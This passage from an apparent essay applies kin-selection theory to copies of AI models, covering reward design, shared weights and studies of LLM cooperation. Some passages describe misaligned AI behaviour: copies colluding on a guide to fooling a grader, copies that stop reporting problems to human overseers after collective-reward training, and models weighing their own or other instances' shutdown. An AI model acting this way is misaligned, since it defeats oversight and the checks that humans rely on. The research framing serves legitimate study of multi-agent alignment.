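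It can still rise slowly. At z = 0.01, at least one of five copies contributes in only about 5% of sessions, so training includes few examples of contributing. At z = 0 there are no such examples, so nothing changes, whatever the value of κ.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used a collective reward to train a 120-billion-parameter model to run organisations of up to nine copies. They compare the weights to a gene pool. Over training, the share of team sessions in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. By contrast, Zarov and colleagues note that the makers of Kimi K2.5 froze the sub-agents and trained only the orchestrator that directs them, partly because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result. A frozen sub-agent's score cannot change its own weights, so training gives it no κ.

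Developers can also share only part of the reward. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, controlled a team of five heroes with five replicas of one network. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called team spirit, τ, which mixes a hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

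A hero's own reward makes up 1/n of the average, so its total weight is (1 − τ) + τ/n. Each teammate's reward has a weight of τ/n. Dividing the second by the first gives:

κ = τ / [n(1 − τ) + τ]

For τ = 0.5 and n = 5, κ is only 1/6, because the shared half of the reward is split five ways. In the running example, this lowers the helping threshold from 0.83 to 0.49. Removing the threshold would require a τ of about 0.94. Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1 but found that lower values early in training gave each hero a clearer signal about its own skills.

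In the same system, shared weights did not determine κ. Each hero's reward also subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes. At τ = 1, a hero's own reward and each teammate's reward have a coefficient of 1/5, and each enemy's has a coefficient of −1/5. In 80% of training games, the latest network played against itself, so the enemies were replicas too. In those games, each replica therefore had a κ of 1 towards its four teammates and −1 towards its five enemies, although all ten had identical weights.

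Unlike relatedness, a reward weight can exceed 1. *Coevolving with the Other You* (2024) trained two language models, each on its own reward plus λ times the other's, so λ is κ. It tried values of λ from −5 to 5 and found much lower task rewards when λ was negative.

In the experiments by Rosseau and colleagues, κ was the fraction of matching artificial genes. Each of the 64 agents learned its own table of values for every opponent instead of sharing a network, so the weight on others' rewards came entirely from the formula. The result was the same whether the population started with all defectors, all cooperators or a mixture. The gain function predicts this for a linear game, which has no tipping point, so the experiment cannot show what such agents would do with the guide.

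In a second experiment, the agents could no longer tell opponents apart and were placed in eight communities, each with a single genome. Cooperation was more common under the shared reward and when communities had few links to each other. Some cooperation arose without shared rewards, so cooperation alone did not show that κ was positive.

### Scoring copies against each other

A developer might instead reward each copy for beating the average of its own group. A copy's own score then has a weight of 1 − 1/n, since it is also part of the average, and each of the others has a weight of −1/n. Therefore:

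κ = −1 / (n − 1)

For five copies, κ is −1/4, which makes M, the total weight on everyone who benefits, zero. A chapter raises the writer's benefit and the group's average benefit by the same amount, so the benefit cancels out. The writer also loses 4 points by writing it, which lowers the average by 0.8, so the writer drops 3.2 points relative to the average. Contributing to a good that everyone shares therefore always lowers a copy's relative score, however valuable the good is.

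Developers can easily set up this kind of reward by accident. Many training algorithms for language models run several attempts at one task and use their average score as the baseline. This is harmless if the attempts are separate, but if they share a folder, the baseline includes the scores of copies that read the guide. Averaging over several groups reduces the problem, since κ = −1/(Gn − 1) for G groups of n copies. In Jha and colleagues' individual-reward condition, the baseline covered eight teams of four, so κ = −1/31.

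*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes a library that offers an explicit choice of three reward models. Agents can keep their own rewards, work in a fully cooperative setting or play a zero-sum game in which each agent's reward reduces the others' total by the same amount. If the cooperative model gives every agent the sum of all rewards, and the others split each loss equally in the zero-sum model, the three models correspond to κ = 0, 1 and −1/(n − 1), respectively. Changing the reward model could therefore make the same copies compete instead of helping each other.

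The table shows the running example under each reward, with the usual cost and with a cost of 10. As in step two, a number is the helping threshold, "all" means contribution rises to 1, and "none" means it falls to 0.

| What each of five copies is rewarded for | κ | γ = 4 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the group's scores | 1 | all | 0.38 |
| Own score and group average, with τ = 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.49 | none |
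| Own score | 0 | 0.83 | none |
| Own score minus the average of eight groups | −1/39 | 0.91 | none |
| Own score minus the group's average | −1/4 | none | none |

### Local competition and clones

The closest biological parallel to scoring copies against each other is the competition between relatives described in step three, which can cancel the advantage of helping them. Peter Taylor showed this cancellation in a standard model in 1992. Peña and colleagues add that κ equals ordinary relatedness only when competition is completely global, and that κ can be negative when competition is very local, for example if the young compete before they disperse.

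Even clones don't necessarily help each other. Suppose a group of genetically identical animals has a fixed number of breeding places, and no offspring enter or leave. Relatedness within the group is 1 when measured against the wider population. But if one animal helps another raise more young, those young take places from others with the same genes, so the gene for helping doesn't become more common. It can spread only if some young from more productive groups can take places elsewhere.

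Training on scores relative to the group's average is even less favourable to helping. The five relative scores always add up to zero, but the copies that wrote chapters score below the average and the others score above it, so the algorithm makes writing less likely in the weights that all five share. Natural selection would leave the clones' genes as common as before, because it acts on genetic differences and the group has none. Training can act on differences in behaviour between copies with identical weights.

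### Robots with an artificial fitness

Robots don't reproduce on their own, so Waibel and colleagues defined fitness in their experiments by making each robot's chance of passing on its genome proportional to its own food score. Robots competed for descendants across the whole population of 1,600, not just within their own groups, so κ was equal to r.

The experimenters grouped seven clones of one robot with one unrelated robot to get an r of about 0.75. In such a group, 42 of the 56 ordered pairs of robots are clones of each other. They used three sets of clones, with three, three and two members, to get an r of about 0.25.

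Hamilton's rule held even though many mutations had large effects. In the two conditions tested for this, 45% and 14% of random mutations changed how often a robot shared food by more than a quarter. This is reassuring for games like the linear guide, where payoffs add together, so a large change in behaviour is beneficial if and only if a small one in the same direction is. It is not reassuring for the running example, where each chapter makes the others more valuable.

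In an earlier design, described in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, pushing a large token to the wall took at least two robots and gave one unit of fitness to each of the ten robots in the group. A small token gave one unit only to the robot that pushed it. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that groups of unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots worked together on the large ones even though this lowered their own fitness.

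These experiments show that relatedness predicts altruism among machines when whole genomes compete and clones are grouped together. Reinforcement learning on one set of weights meets neither condition. A developer or a market choosing between entire models is a closer match.

### Choosing between whole models

Suppose a developer runs two versions of a model in separate teams and keeps the version whose copies score more on average. Each copy is still scored individually, but copies of a version always work together, so the version that writes guides benefits from every chapter. When the versions differ only slightly, κ = 1. Training on the same individual scores gave κ = 0, because κ depends on what the process compares, and training compared acts within one version.

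The value of κ changes if users choose the model. If each user picks a model for one place in a mixed group, and a new version's groupmates almost never run that version, κ is close to 0. If a company switches all five places at once, κ returns to 1. If users judge a model by whether it beat the other members of its group, κ can fall below 0, as it does in training.

Two of these processes may act on the same model. A developer could train on own scores every day, with κ = 0, and choose between finished versions every few months, with κ = 1. Training would then discourage writing the guide in the running example below a threshold of 0.83, while the choice between versions would favour any version that writes more of it. The net effect depends on how far and how often each process changes the model, so knowing both values of κ isn't enough to predict it.

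The choice also depends on what the chooser can observe. Five copies that write a guide to fooling the grader each score about 9.19 points at γ = 4, the same as with an honest guide, but the company loses 20 points' worth of software. A developer that selects on the grader's scores will favour the colluding version, while customers who check whether the software works will drop it.

Reproductive success has no obvious equivalent for a model. For future simulations, Rosseau and colleagues propose one reward that counts each distinct genome once for as long as any carrier is alive, and another that counts births minus deaths. If four of five identical agents died, the first reward would stay the same and the second would fall by four. For a deployed model, the corresponding measures might be whether the model remains in use and how many sessions it runs. A willingness to end its own sessions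 would lower only the second measure.

### Changes during a session

A copy can change its behaviour within a session without any change to its weights, because what it has read affects what it does next. Training can prepare a model to do this. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the broad class that includes language models, against varied co-players. The models learned to work out a best response to their current co-player during an episode, without further training. Weis and colleagues argue that this ability offers a route to cooperation between self-interested agents.

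For such a change, κ is 0 if the copy seeks only its own score and 1 if it seeks the group's total. A copy that reasons evidentially would use the similarity score b from step three as κ. What the copy learned is lost when the session ends, unless someone trains on the record or passes it to a later copy.

Reading the folder can change the outcome even at κ = 0. Suppose the five copies in the running example each decide once, in turn, whether to write a chapter, and can see how many exist. If four exist, the last copy gains about 1.06 points by writing the fifth. If three exist, the fourth copy loses 0.625 points on its own chapter, but it can foresee that writing it will lead the last copy to add a chapter worth 5.06 points to everyone. The same reasoning applies to each earlier copy, so five copies that care only about their own scores, and expect each other to reason this way, will write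 the whole guide.

That solution is fragile. If one early copy skips its chapter, the last copy no longer gains by writing, and the copies before it lose their reason to write too. It also depends on a fixed order. If any copy can wait to see what the others do, every copy may wait, as the copies with private numbers did when Jha and colleagues rewarded them individually.

### Whether a trained weight lasts

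The κ of a training scheme describes the direction in which training changes the model. The trained model may not put the same weight on other copies' scores in a new situation. Zarov and colleagues tested whether it does by giving their model a set of social games at intervals during training.

In a public-goods game, the copies' contributions reached 81% of the maximum at training step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to about half by step 200, no higher than at step 50. Later copies still gave generously at first, but in 71% of runs from step 150 onwards nobody contributed in the final round. If contributions raised the group's total, as in the standard version of this game, a lasting κ of 1 would have kept them high. When copies could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. The model had apparently learned to cooperate when the situation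 rewarded it, rather than to value the group's total in every situation.

The collective reward also left out people outside the group. In Zarov and colleagues' safety tests, copies almost always refused to take harmful actions, but they became less likely to report problems to humans. In a scenario about taking control from a human committee, the copies reported to an independent inspector or petitioned the committee in every run at step 50. From step 100 onwards, they did so in at most 7% of runs. Reports in a cyberattack scenario fell from 77% of runs to none, while in a whistleblowing scenario they fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this.

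### Perfect copies can still be stuck

Even a κ of 1 does not guarantee that copies will cooperate. Raise the cost of a chapter to 10 points and reward every copy with the group's total. The total then depends on the number of contributors as follows:

| Contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group total | 0 | −5 | −7.5 | −6.25 | 0.625 | 15.94 |

If all five contribute, each copy gains about 3.19 points, but the first two chapters each make the group worse off. The threshold is z* = 2[(10/5)^(1/4) − 1], or about 0.38. A model that contributes with probability 0.2 will learn to contribute less, even though all its copies share the same weights and reward.

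Small steps fail here because they first make outcomes worse. As z rises from 0, the expected group total falls to about −5.1 at z = 0.38, and it does not become positive until z is about 0.7. Chance successes are too rare to solve this. At z = 0.1, all five copies contribute together about once in 100,000 sessions, and the far more common sessions with one or two contributors train the model to stop contributing.

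Switching all the copies at once avoids the problem. If a developer compares a version that always contributes with one that never does, copies of the first will score 3.19 points each and copies of the second will score 0, so the developer will keep the first. But someone has to build that version first, and gradual training from a low starting point won't produce it. A prompt that assigns one chapter to each copy would also work, as would letting the copies see the folder and decide in a fixed order, since at κ = 1 each copy can predict that later ones will finish what it starts.

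The model trained by Zarov and colleagues had a similar difficulty in a stag hunt. The hunt succeeded only if at least six of the eight copies chose the stag, while a copy that chose the hare always received 4 tokens. Over training, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. The copies wrote more often that the hare was safe and that too few others might join the hunt, but they did not talk more about self-interest. A copy with κ = 1 would have the same reason for caution, because choosing the stag with too few partners loses the group 4 certain tokens and gains it nothing.

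## Do language models cooperate more with their own copies?

When copies change their behaviour by reasoning during a session, κ depends on their preferences and their expectations of each other. A copy may cooperate because it expects the other copies to make the same choice, an expectation measured by the similarity score b. It may also cooperate because it values the other copies' gains. Experiments can separate these two reasons. If two models choose at the same time and each values only its own points, extra cooperation between similar models must come from expectations. If only one model has a choice to make, only the value it places on the other's gain can explain its cooperation.

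The evidence also has to compare how often a model cooperates with its copies and how often it cooperates with others. If it cooperates 70% of the time with both, relatedness does not explain its cooperation.

### Expecting the other player to choose the same way

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models the one-shot prisoner's dilemma described in step three. They told each model to maximise its own points and told it, as a score from 0% to 100%, how similarly the two players "reason and come to conclusions". Each model answered ten times at each score.

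When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Adding the score had very different effects:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, with full cooperation starting at a score of 60–80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
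| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Close to random throughout, rising slowly |

Claude's drop in cooperation at 100% is odd, since that score describes a perfect copy. In one answer at 80%, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4, so it cooperated. In an answer at 100%, it noted that both players reason identically and that defecting is better whatever the other does, and it concluded that both would defect. GPT 5.4 mini argued the same way. Hofstadter's superrational player also assumes that both players will reach the same conclusion, but decides to cooperate.

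The models that did respond to the score had mostly selfish motives. Kundu and colleagues had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Every model gave weight to maximising its own payoff. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers, but the models rarely showed concern for the players' combined payoff. This is partly because the prompt asked each model to maximise its own points. Still, it means the score changed what a model expected of the other player without changing how much it valued the other's points.

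If the score works like relatedness, the score at which models switch to cooperating should change with the payoffs as Hamilton's rule requires. In this game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2, so the predicted cutoff is a coefficient of 1/2. Kundu and colleagues also tested gifts of 5 and 10 points, with the cooperator still giving up 1. This lowers the predicted cutoff to 1/5 and 1/10, and their similarity equilibrium gives the same values. With these larger gifts, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10–30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 does not change the predicted cutoff, and it made no clear difference to any model's behaviour.

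For those three models, a number in the prompt functioned like r in Hamilton's rule. The fit is only approximate, because the cutoff with the original payoffs is 50% and full cooperation started somewhat higher. The fit improved when Gemini reasoned for longer, which made its switch from defecting to cooperating sharper. More capable models may also be more open to this kind of reasoning. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

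### More players and other games

Similarity scores worked much less well with more than two players, and the guide has five potential contributors. In the three-player public-goods game from step three, Gemini still cooperated at high rates at similarity scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek's and Gemma's cooperation rates never exceeded 42%, and Gemma contributed only at a score of 100%. Claude stopped contributing altogether.

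Because this game is linear, a player's expected payoff depends on the average number of followers. It doesn't depend on the chance that both other players follow, which Kundu and colleagues point out is only 25% at a score of 50%. Contributing one unit changes a player's expected payoff by b − 0.5 units, a gain of 0.3 at a score of 80%. Most of the models therefore failed to contribute even when doing so would have raised their own expected payoff. Copies writing a guide would find their payoffs harder to calculate, because each would have four co-players and the value of each chapter would depend on the others.

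In a stag hunt, two players each get 5 points if both hunt the stag. A player that hunts the hare gets 3 points whatever the other does, and a player that hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Most models hunted the stag in this game even without a score, because the stag is the better choice if the other player is likely to choose it. The score mattered mainly when it was low, which made the models less likely to hunt the stag. Claude hunted the stag less often at any score below 80% than with no score, though never less than half the time.

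The similarity equilibrium does not predict this caution, since mutual stag hunting is stable at every value of b. Mutual hare hunting stops being stable when b exceeds 0.6. Below that value both outcomes are stable, so a player has to guess which one the other expects. The score seems to have influenced that guess. In the gain function, by contrast, relatedness changes the value of contributing, not a player's estimate of how many others will contribute.

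The game of chicken shows how models can misread a score. Two drivers head towards each other. If both go straight, each loses 10 points. If only one goes straight, that driver gains 1 point and the other loses 1. Without a score, most models swerved about 90% of the time, which is the standard equilibrium, and almost any score made them swerve more. At a score of 0%, however, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time and Gemma always went straight. The rationale was that a completely different player would not also go straight. This treats 0% as a coefficient of −1, where the other player does the opposite, rather than 0, where its choice is unrelated. If two copies of Gemma both received a score of 0%, they would presumably both go straight and lose 10 points each.

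### Shared reasoning without a shared identity

A high similarity score and being told that the other player is a copy both suggest that the other player will choose the same way. But a different model may reason similarly, and a copy with a different prompt may not. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested which of the two cues matters in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves. Their apparent favouritism towards copies came from expecting a matching choice.

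Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational pushed different model families in opposite directions. The answers that Kundu and colleagues collected suggest this could happen if one model takes rationality to mean choosing the dominant action, which is to defect, while another takes it to mean choosing the action that would be best if both players chose it.

Copies in a real deployment will rarely be given a similarity score, so they would have to estimate one. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do this. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents saw either the full history of their interactions with each other or a record of how each had played against the same scripted characters. Agents that planned optimally settled into stable cooperation in simple social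 dilemmas, where classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

Meulemans and colleagues explain this with an agent that is uncertain about how it makes decisions. If its partner has behaved as it has, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the partner will cooperate too. Their "embedded equilibrium" replaces the Nash equilibrium for such agents. Each agent's games against the same scripted characters are especially useful evidence, because two agents that have never met have had no chance to reward or punish each other, so ordinary reciprocity cannot explain why they would cooperate when they first meet.

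Copies that estimate b from behaviour could misclassify each other as unrelated models if their prompts and tasks differed. They could also misclassify a rival company's model as a copy if it behaved the same way.

### Valuing another model's gain

Perrault and Wilder removed the second player's choice. In their fictional environment, each instance of a model has a balance of credits and pays 10 per round for computing. An instance whose balance falls below zero is permanently shut down. The model chooses between packages that set the credits for itself and for another instance. Because the other instance is never given the question and has no matching decision to make, the rate at which the model gives up its own credits to increase the other's is close to a direct measure of κ as a preference.

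The researchers varied the description of the other instance. These are the results for GPT Sol 5.6 when the other instance would not learn of its choice:

| Description of the other instance | Weight on its credits | Accepts own shutdown so that the other gets 10,000 credits | Accepts the other's shutdown for 100 credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Same as own | Often | Often |
| Fork | Same as own | Almost never | Typically under half the time |
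| Different weights, similar goals | Same as own | Almost never | Typically under half the time |
| Different weights, similar capabilities | Lower | Almost never | Often |
| Same weights, with the same or a different history | Lower | Almost never | Typically under half the time |

In the first two rows, Sol would often accept its own shutdown for a continuation but almost never for a fork, though the results should be identical. The prompts differed only in the words "continuation" and "fork", and both described the other instance as duplicating the model's entire context up to that moment. The weights and history are the same in both cases, and no definition of relatedness distinguishes them. Any practical reason a model has for helping one, such as shared goals or the ability to predict its behaviour, applies equally to the other.

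Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol places some value on the other instance's welfare for its own sake, and that this value depends on how close the description makes the other seem. Another reading is that "continuation" suggests the same agent carries on, so the shutdown is hardly a loss. This would also explain why Sol was so willing to let its continuation shut down for only 100 credits. If the two are one agent, only the total matters, and Sol did act as though it were maximising the sum of the two balances. On either reading, changing one word changed the outcome, even though the facts about weights and history stayed the same.

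The last row supports the same conclusion. An instance with the same weights and history is equivalent to a fork, but Sol valued that instance's credits less than those of an instance that the prompt called a fork, and less than those of a model with different weights and similar goals.

Two further settings tested whether Sol had practical reasons for cooperating. When told that future partners would see its choices, Sol gave more weight to others' credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred, as an agent concerned with its reputation would. In the other setting, Sol was told that the same evaluation would run many times under random conditions, and that success meant a high average balance. A model that reasons superrationally should then help its copies, because in other runs it will be the one that needs help. Sol instead became much less willing to give up credits for anyone. GLM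 5.3 behaved similarly in both settings.

Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own, whatever their weights or history. It accepted its own shutdown to keep others running and refused offers that would shut them down. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to see shut down. Copies of a model like this would probably help each other, but they would help unrelated models just as readily. Fable valued the credits of its continuation and its fork above those of other models only in the setting with repeated evaluations.

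Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly change current models' behaviour, so these values may not carry over to other settings. The environment is also obviously artificial. GLM mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation in 19% of its answers in the basic setting, and in 46% when the prompt said so. In the same experiment, several large changes in Sol's behaviour left little or no trace in the summaries of its reasoning, which weakens the evidence from written reasoning in other studies.

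### Named copies and real copies

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a 20-round public-goods game, using some prompts that described a stranger as a copy and others that left a real copy unidentified. In each round, every player received 10 points and could contribute some to a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, the contributor loses 0.2 points for each point contributed, and the other player gains 0.8. In a single round, Hamilton's rule would therefore favor contributing only if relatedness were above 1/4. Over 20 rounds, reciprocity can also sustain cooperation.

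In the first two studies, no model ever faced a copy. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name. It also told some models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff. The table shows how much the false name changed the average contribution per round, in points out of 10:

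| Model | First study, both collective | First study, both selfish | Second study, both collective | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, telling models they were playing against themselves made those with selfish prompts more generous and those with collective prompts less generous. The increase fits the idea that the models expected a copy to match them, but the decrease doesn't, because a positive relatedness coefficient should raise contributions under both prompts. Long and Teplica suggest that models with collective prompts may have become wary of being exploited, but the models' reasoning rarely mentioned playing against themselves. Reciprocity can't account for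 all of the effect, since gaps of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round for every model except Llama.

The second study reworded the prompts, asked for a number without reasoning, and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name in every round. Most of the differences shrank to less than 1 point, and for Llama and Qwen3 the gain among selfish models became a small loss. The repetition may have contributed to the first study's result. In one game, Claude complained about the seventh reminder that it was playing against Claude and interpreted the reminders as increasingly emphasizing competition.

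The third study used real copies. Four instances of one model played each other with the same instructions, and the prompt again either named the model or mentioned only another AI agent. The weights were identical in both conditions, so only the information given to the models changed. The difference was significant for seven of the 12 combinations of model and instruction. When the prompt named the model, copies of Claude with collective instructions contributed up to 2.5 points more per round, whereas naming it had reduced Claude's contributions in the first study. Copies of Qwen3 with selfish instructions also contributed up to 2.5 points more, copies of Llama with selfish instructions contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change.

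Falsely telling a model that the other players are its copies can change its behaviour, and real copies behave differently depending on whether they are told. These studies don't show whether real copies would cooperate more than different models would if neither player knew who the other was. The third study used groups of four and the first two used pairs, so its contribution levels are not comparable with theirs. A clean test would keep the prompt and group size fixed and secretly replace some of the copies with another model.

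Models can cooperate more when told they are similar to the other player, even if the claim contains no information. In some of Kundu and colleagues' prompts, the similarity score supposedly came from comparing the players' random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as this score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly did not respond to it, but when the score reached 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was currently unavailable. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar effect in people, who were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

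Rewording a true similarity score can undo its effect. When the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude always defected. Gemini's behavior hardly changed.

Finally, Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models and let the pairs play a game in which mutual defection gives 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score came from agreement on moral dilemmas and 1.02 when it came from a very difficult exam. The same models went from mostly cooperating to almost always defecting when only the questions used to compare them changed.

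### Internal similarity and developer

Researchers can also measure similarity inside the models instead of describing it to them. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) did this for 23 open-weight models in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*. They fed the same texts to each model and recorded the numbers that its layers computed. They then scored all 276 pairs, including each model paired with itself, by how similarly the two models' numbers arranged the texts relative to one another. The pairs later played four games, and a regression removed each model's general tendency to do well or badly with any partner. This adjustment resembles Hamilton's relatedness, which measures similarity relative to the population average.

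More similar pairs did better in all four games. Going from a similarity of 0 to 1, with the score based on Wikipedia text, the regression predicts these changes:

| Game | What a good result requires | Predicted change in result |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One model guesses a word from the other's one-word hint | +88% |
| Public goods | Both models pay into a pot that grows by 30% and is split equally | +35% |
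| Dividing a dollar | Two demands that add up to no more than a dollar | +30% |
| Number guessing | Each model picks a number close to two-thirds of the average | +4.5% |

Potter and colleagues then checked whether simpler facts about a pair explained the pattern. Being the same model, belonging to the same family and being close in size all had significant effects in the cooperation games, but internal similarity had the largest effect. Models from the same family can still differ internally, and the least similar pair was two Gemma 3 models of different sizes, with a score of 0.106.

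This is the strongest evidence that similarity matters when no prompt mentions it, but it isn't evidence of a high κ. Only the public-goods game puts a player's own gain in conflict with the group's, since each dollar a player contributes returns 65 cents to each of the two players. The other games mostly reward mutual understanding. In every game except word guessing, the players also saw each other's choices and reasons after each round. Similarity in the early layers was most strongly associated with the results, which Potter and colleagues think reflects a shared understanding of words and meanings.

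Mutual understanding would change the payoffs but not κ. Copies that understand each other's notes may get more out of a shared guide, which would raise β. But Potter and colleagues also found that more similar pairs produced less varied stories, biographies and haiku. If similar copies think of the same chapters, λ falls, as it did when Bertalanič and Fortuna pooled the answers of debating copies.

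A model's developer also predicts how much the model cooperates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of this variation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. In games of competition and coordination, the models behaved much more alike.

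A developer's earlier models are a poor guide to how much its next model will cooperate, though. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Models with similar average cooperation can also use different strategies. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish a defector. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten.

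These figures measure how cooperative a model is in general, not how much more it cooperates with copies. Differences in general cooperativeness can still produce a high relatedness when it is calculated from logs. Suppose half of all groups consist of copies of a model that cooperates 71.5% of the time, and the other half consist of copies of a model that cooperates 1.5% of the time, with every copy choosing independently. The within-group correlation is then about 0.53, but it drops to 0 if the two models are mixed at random. A company could use that coefficient when choosing between the two models for whole teams, but a copy couldn't use it to predict whether its groupmates will follow its own decision.

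### Which predictor works best

No single experiment has compared the effects of weights, developer, expected shared reasoning, stated closeness and prompt, so any ranking of them is rough. The prompt has the largest demonstrated effect. With the weights fixed, changing the prompt moved six of nine models from never to always cooperating. But its effect is hard to predict without testing the specific model. In *More at Stake* (2026), for example, larger payoffs reversed the effect of a selfish persona on Claude and Gemini.

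Expected shared reasoning best explains why a prompt works when both players choose and each wants its own points. It explains why the cutoffs move with the payoffs and why models treat correlated strangers and correlated copies equally. It cannot explain why Sol treated a continuation and a fork differently, because both share Sol's reasoning equally. Stated closeness better predicts one-sided sacrifices of that kind, at least for Sol. Knowing the developer helps predict a model's general level of cooperation, but only for models already tested.

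Of the five predictors, identical weights are the weakest on their own. Sol gave less importance to an instance with identical weights than to a different model with similar goals, and in Potter and colleagues' games, being the same model mattered less than internal similarity. Identical weights probably matter mostly because they produce similar behaviour and mutual understanding.

A short test of the model itself may be more useful than any of these general predictors. Za and colleagues needed 5 to 10 test scenarios per model to explain about half of the variation in its behaviour in new scenarios.

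In the running example of the five copies and their guide, the choice of model could matter more than the fact that they are copies. If GPT 5.4 mini's behaviour carried over, κ would be 0 and the helping threshold would be 0.83. If Claude Fable 5.1 valued the others' scores as it valued other models' credits, κ would be about 1, and the copies would write the guide from any starting point and would also write it for four strangers.

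## How to test for a tipping point

An experimenter can narrow the wide range of estimates for κ by holding the payoff fixed, starting groups of copies at different levels of contribution, and recording each group's final level. If there is a tipping point, the groups should end in two clusters, one where nearly every copy contributes and one where almost none do.

### The basic test

κ depends on the process that changes the copies' behaviour, so the experimenter has to choose a process first. To test training, a developer could fine-tune a model until each copy writes a chapter with probability 0.6, then train it on the reward of interest. To test reasoning within a session, the experimenter could run the guide game for many rounds and script the first one, so that the copies see a record in which 60% contributed. Asking copies to promise a contribution would not fix the starting level.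 In a volunteer's dilemma with public promises, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that nine models lied 35–41% of the time on average, whether the group had three members or ten.

A control game shows whether the shape of the payoff matters. Suppose every chapter adds 2.64 points to each copy's score, so that five chapters are worth as much as in the running example but have no synergy. With a cost of 4 points, the gain function predicts:

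| Payoff | κ | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.6 | Start at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chapters | 0 | falls | falls | falls |
| Equal chapters | 0.25 | rises | rises | rises |
| Running example | 0 | falls | falls | rises |
| Running example | 0.25 | falls | rises | rises |

In the running example, the threshold is 0.83 at κ = 0 and 0.38 at κ = 0.25, so groups that start at 0.6 fall in the first case and rise in the second. In training, a developer can produce κ = 0 by rewarding each copy for its own score, and κ = 0.25 with a reward that is 37.5% own score and 62.5% group average. When copies reason during a session, κ is unknown, and the test is a way to estimate it. If groups rise from 0.6 and fall from 0.3, κ is between about 0.10 and 0.32.

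That estimate assumes that a copy really loses 4 points by writing a chapter. If a copy likes writing documentation enough to value each chapter at more than about 1.14 points, groups will rise from 0.6 even at κ = 0. The experimenter can check this by having a copy work alone, offering it various rewards for writing a chapter nobody else will read, and noting the lowest reward at which it writes one.

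A volunteer's dilemma is a useful second control because it should have no tipping point. *M3-BENCH* (2026) includes a five-player version in which one volunteer is enough to give everyone 8 points, and each volunteer loses 3. The gain function predicts that groups will settle at a volunteering probability of 0.22 if κ = 0 and 0.34 if κ = 0.25, wherever they start. If groups still split into two clusters, something other than the payoff is causing the split.

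### Chance in small groups

In a group of five, copies can cross a threshold by chance. Suppose each copy writes with probability 0.6 in the first round, and afterwards writes only if its inclusive gain would have been positive given what the other four did in the previous round. At κ = 0.25, the group reaches full contribution if at least two copies write in the first round, which happens 91% of the time. At κ = 0, all five must write in the first round, which happens 8% of the time. So about one group in twelve ends up in the wrong cluster at either value of κ.

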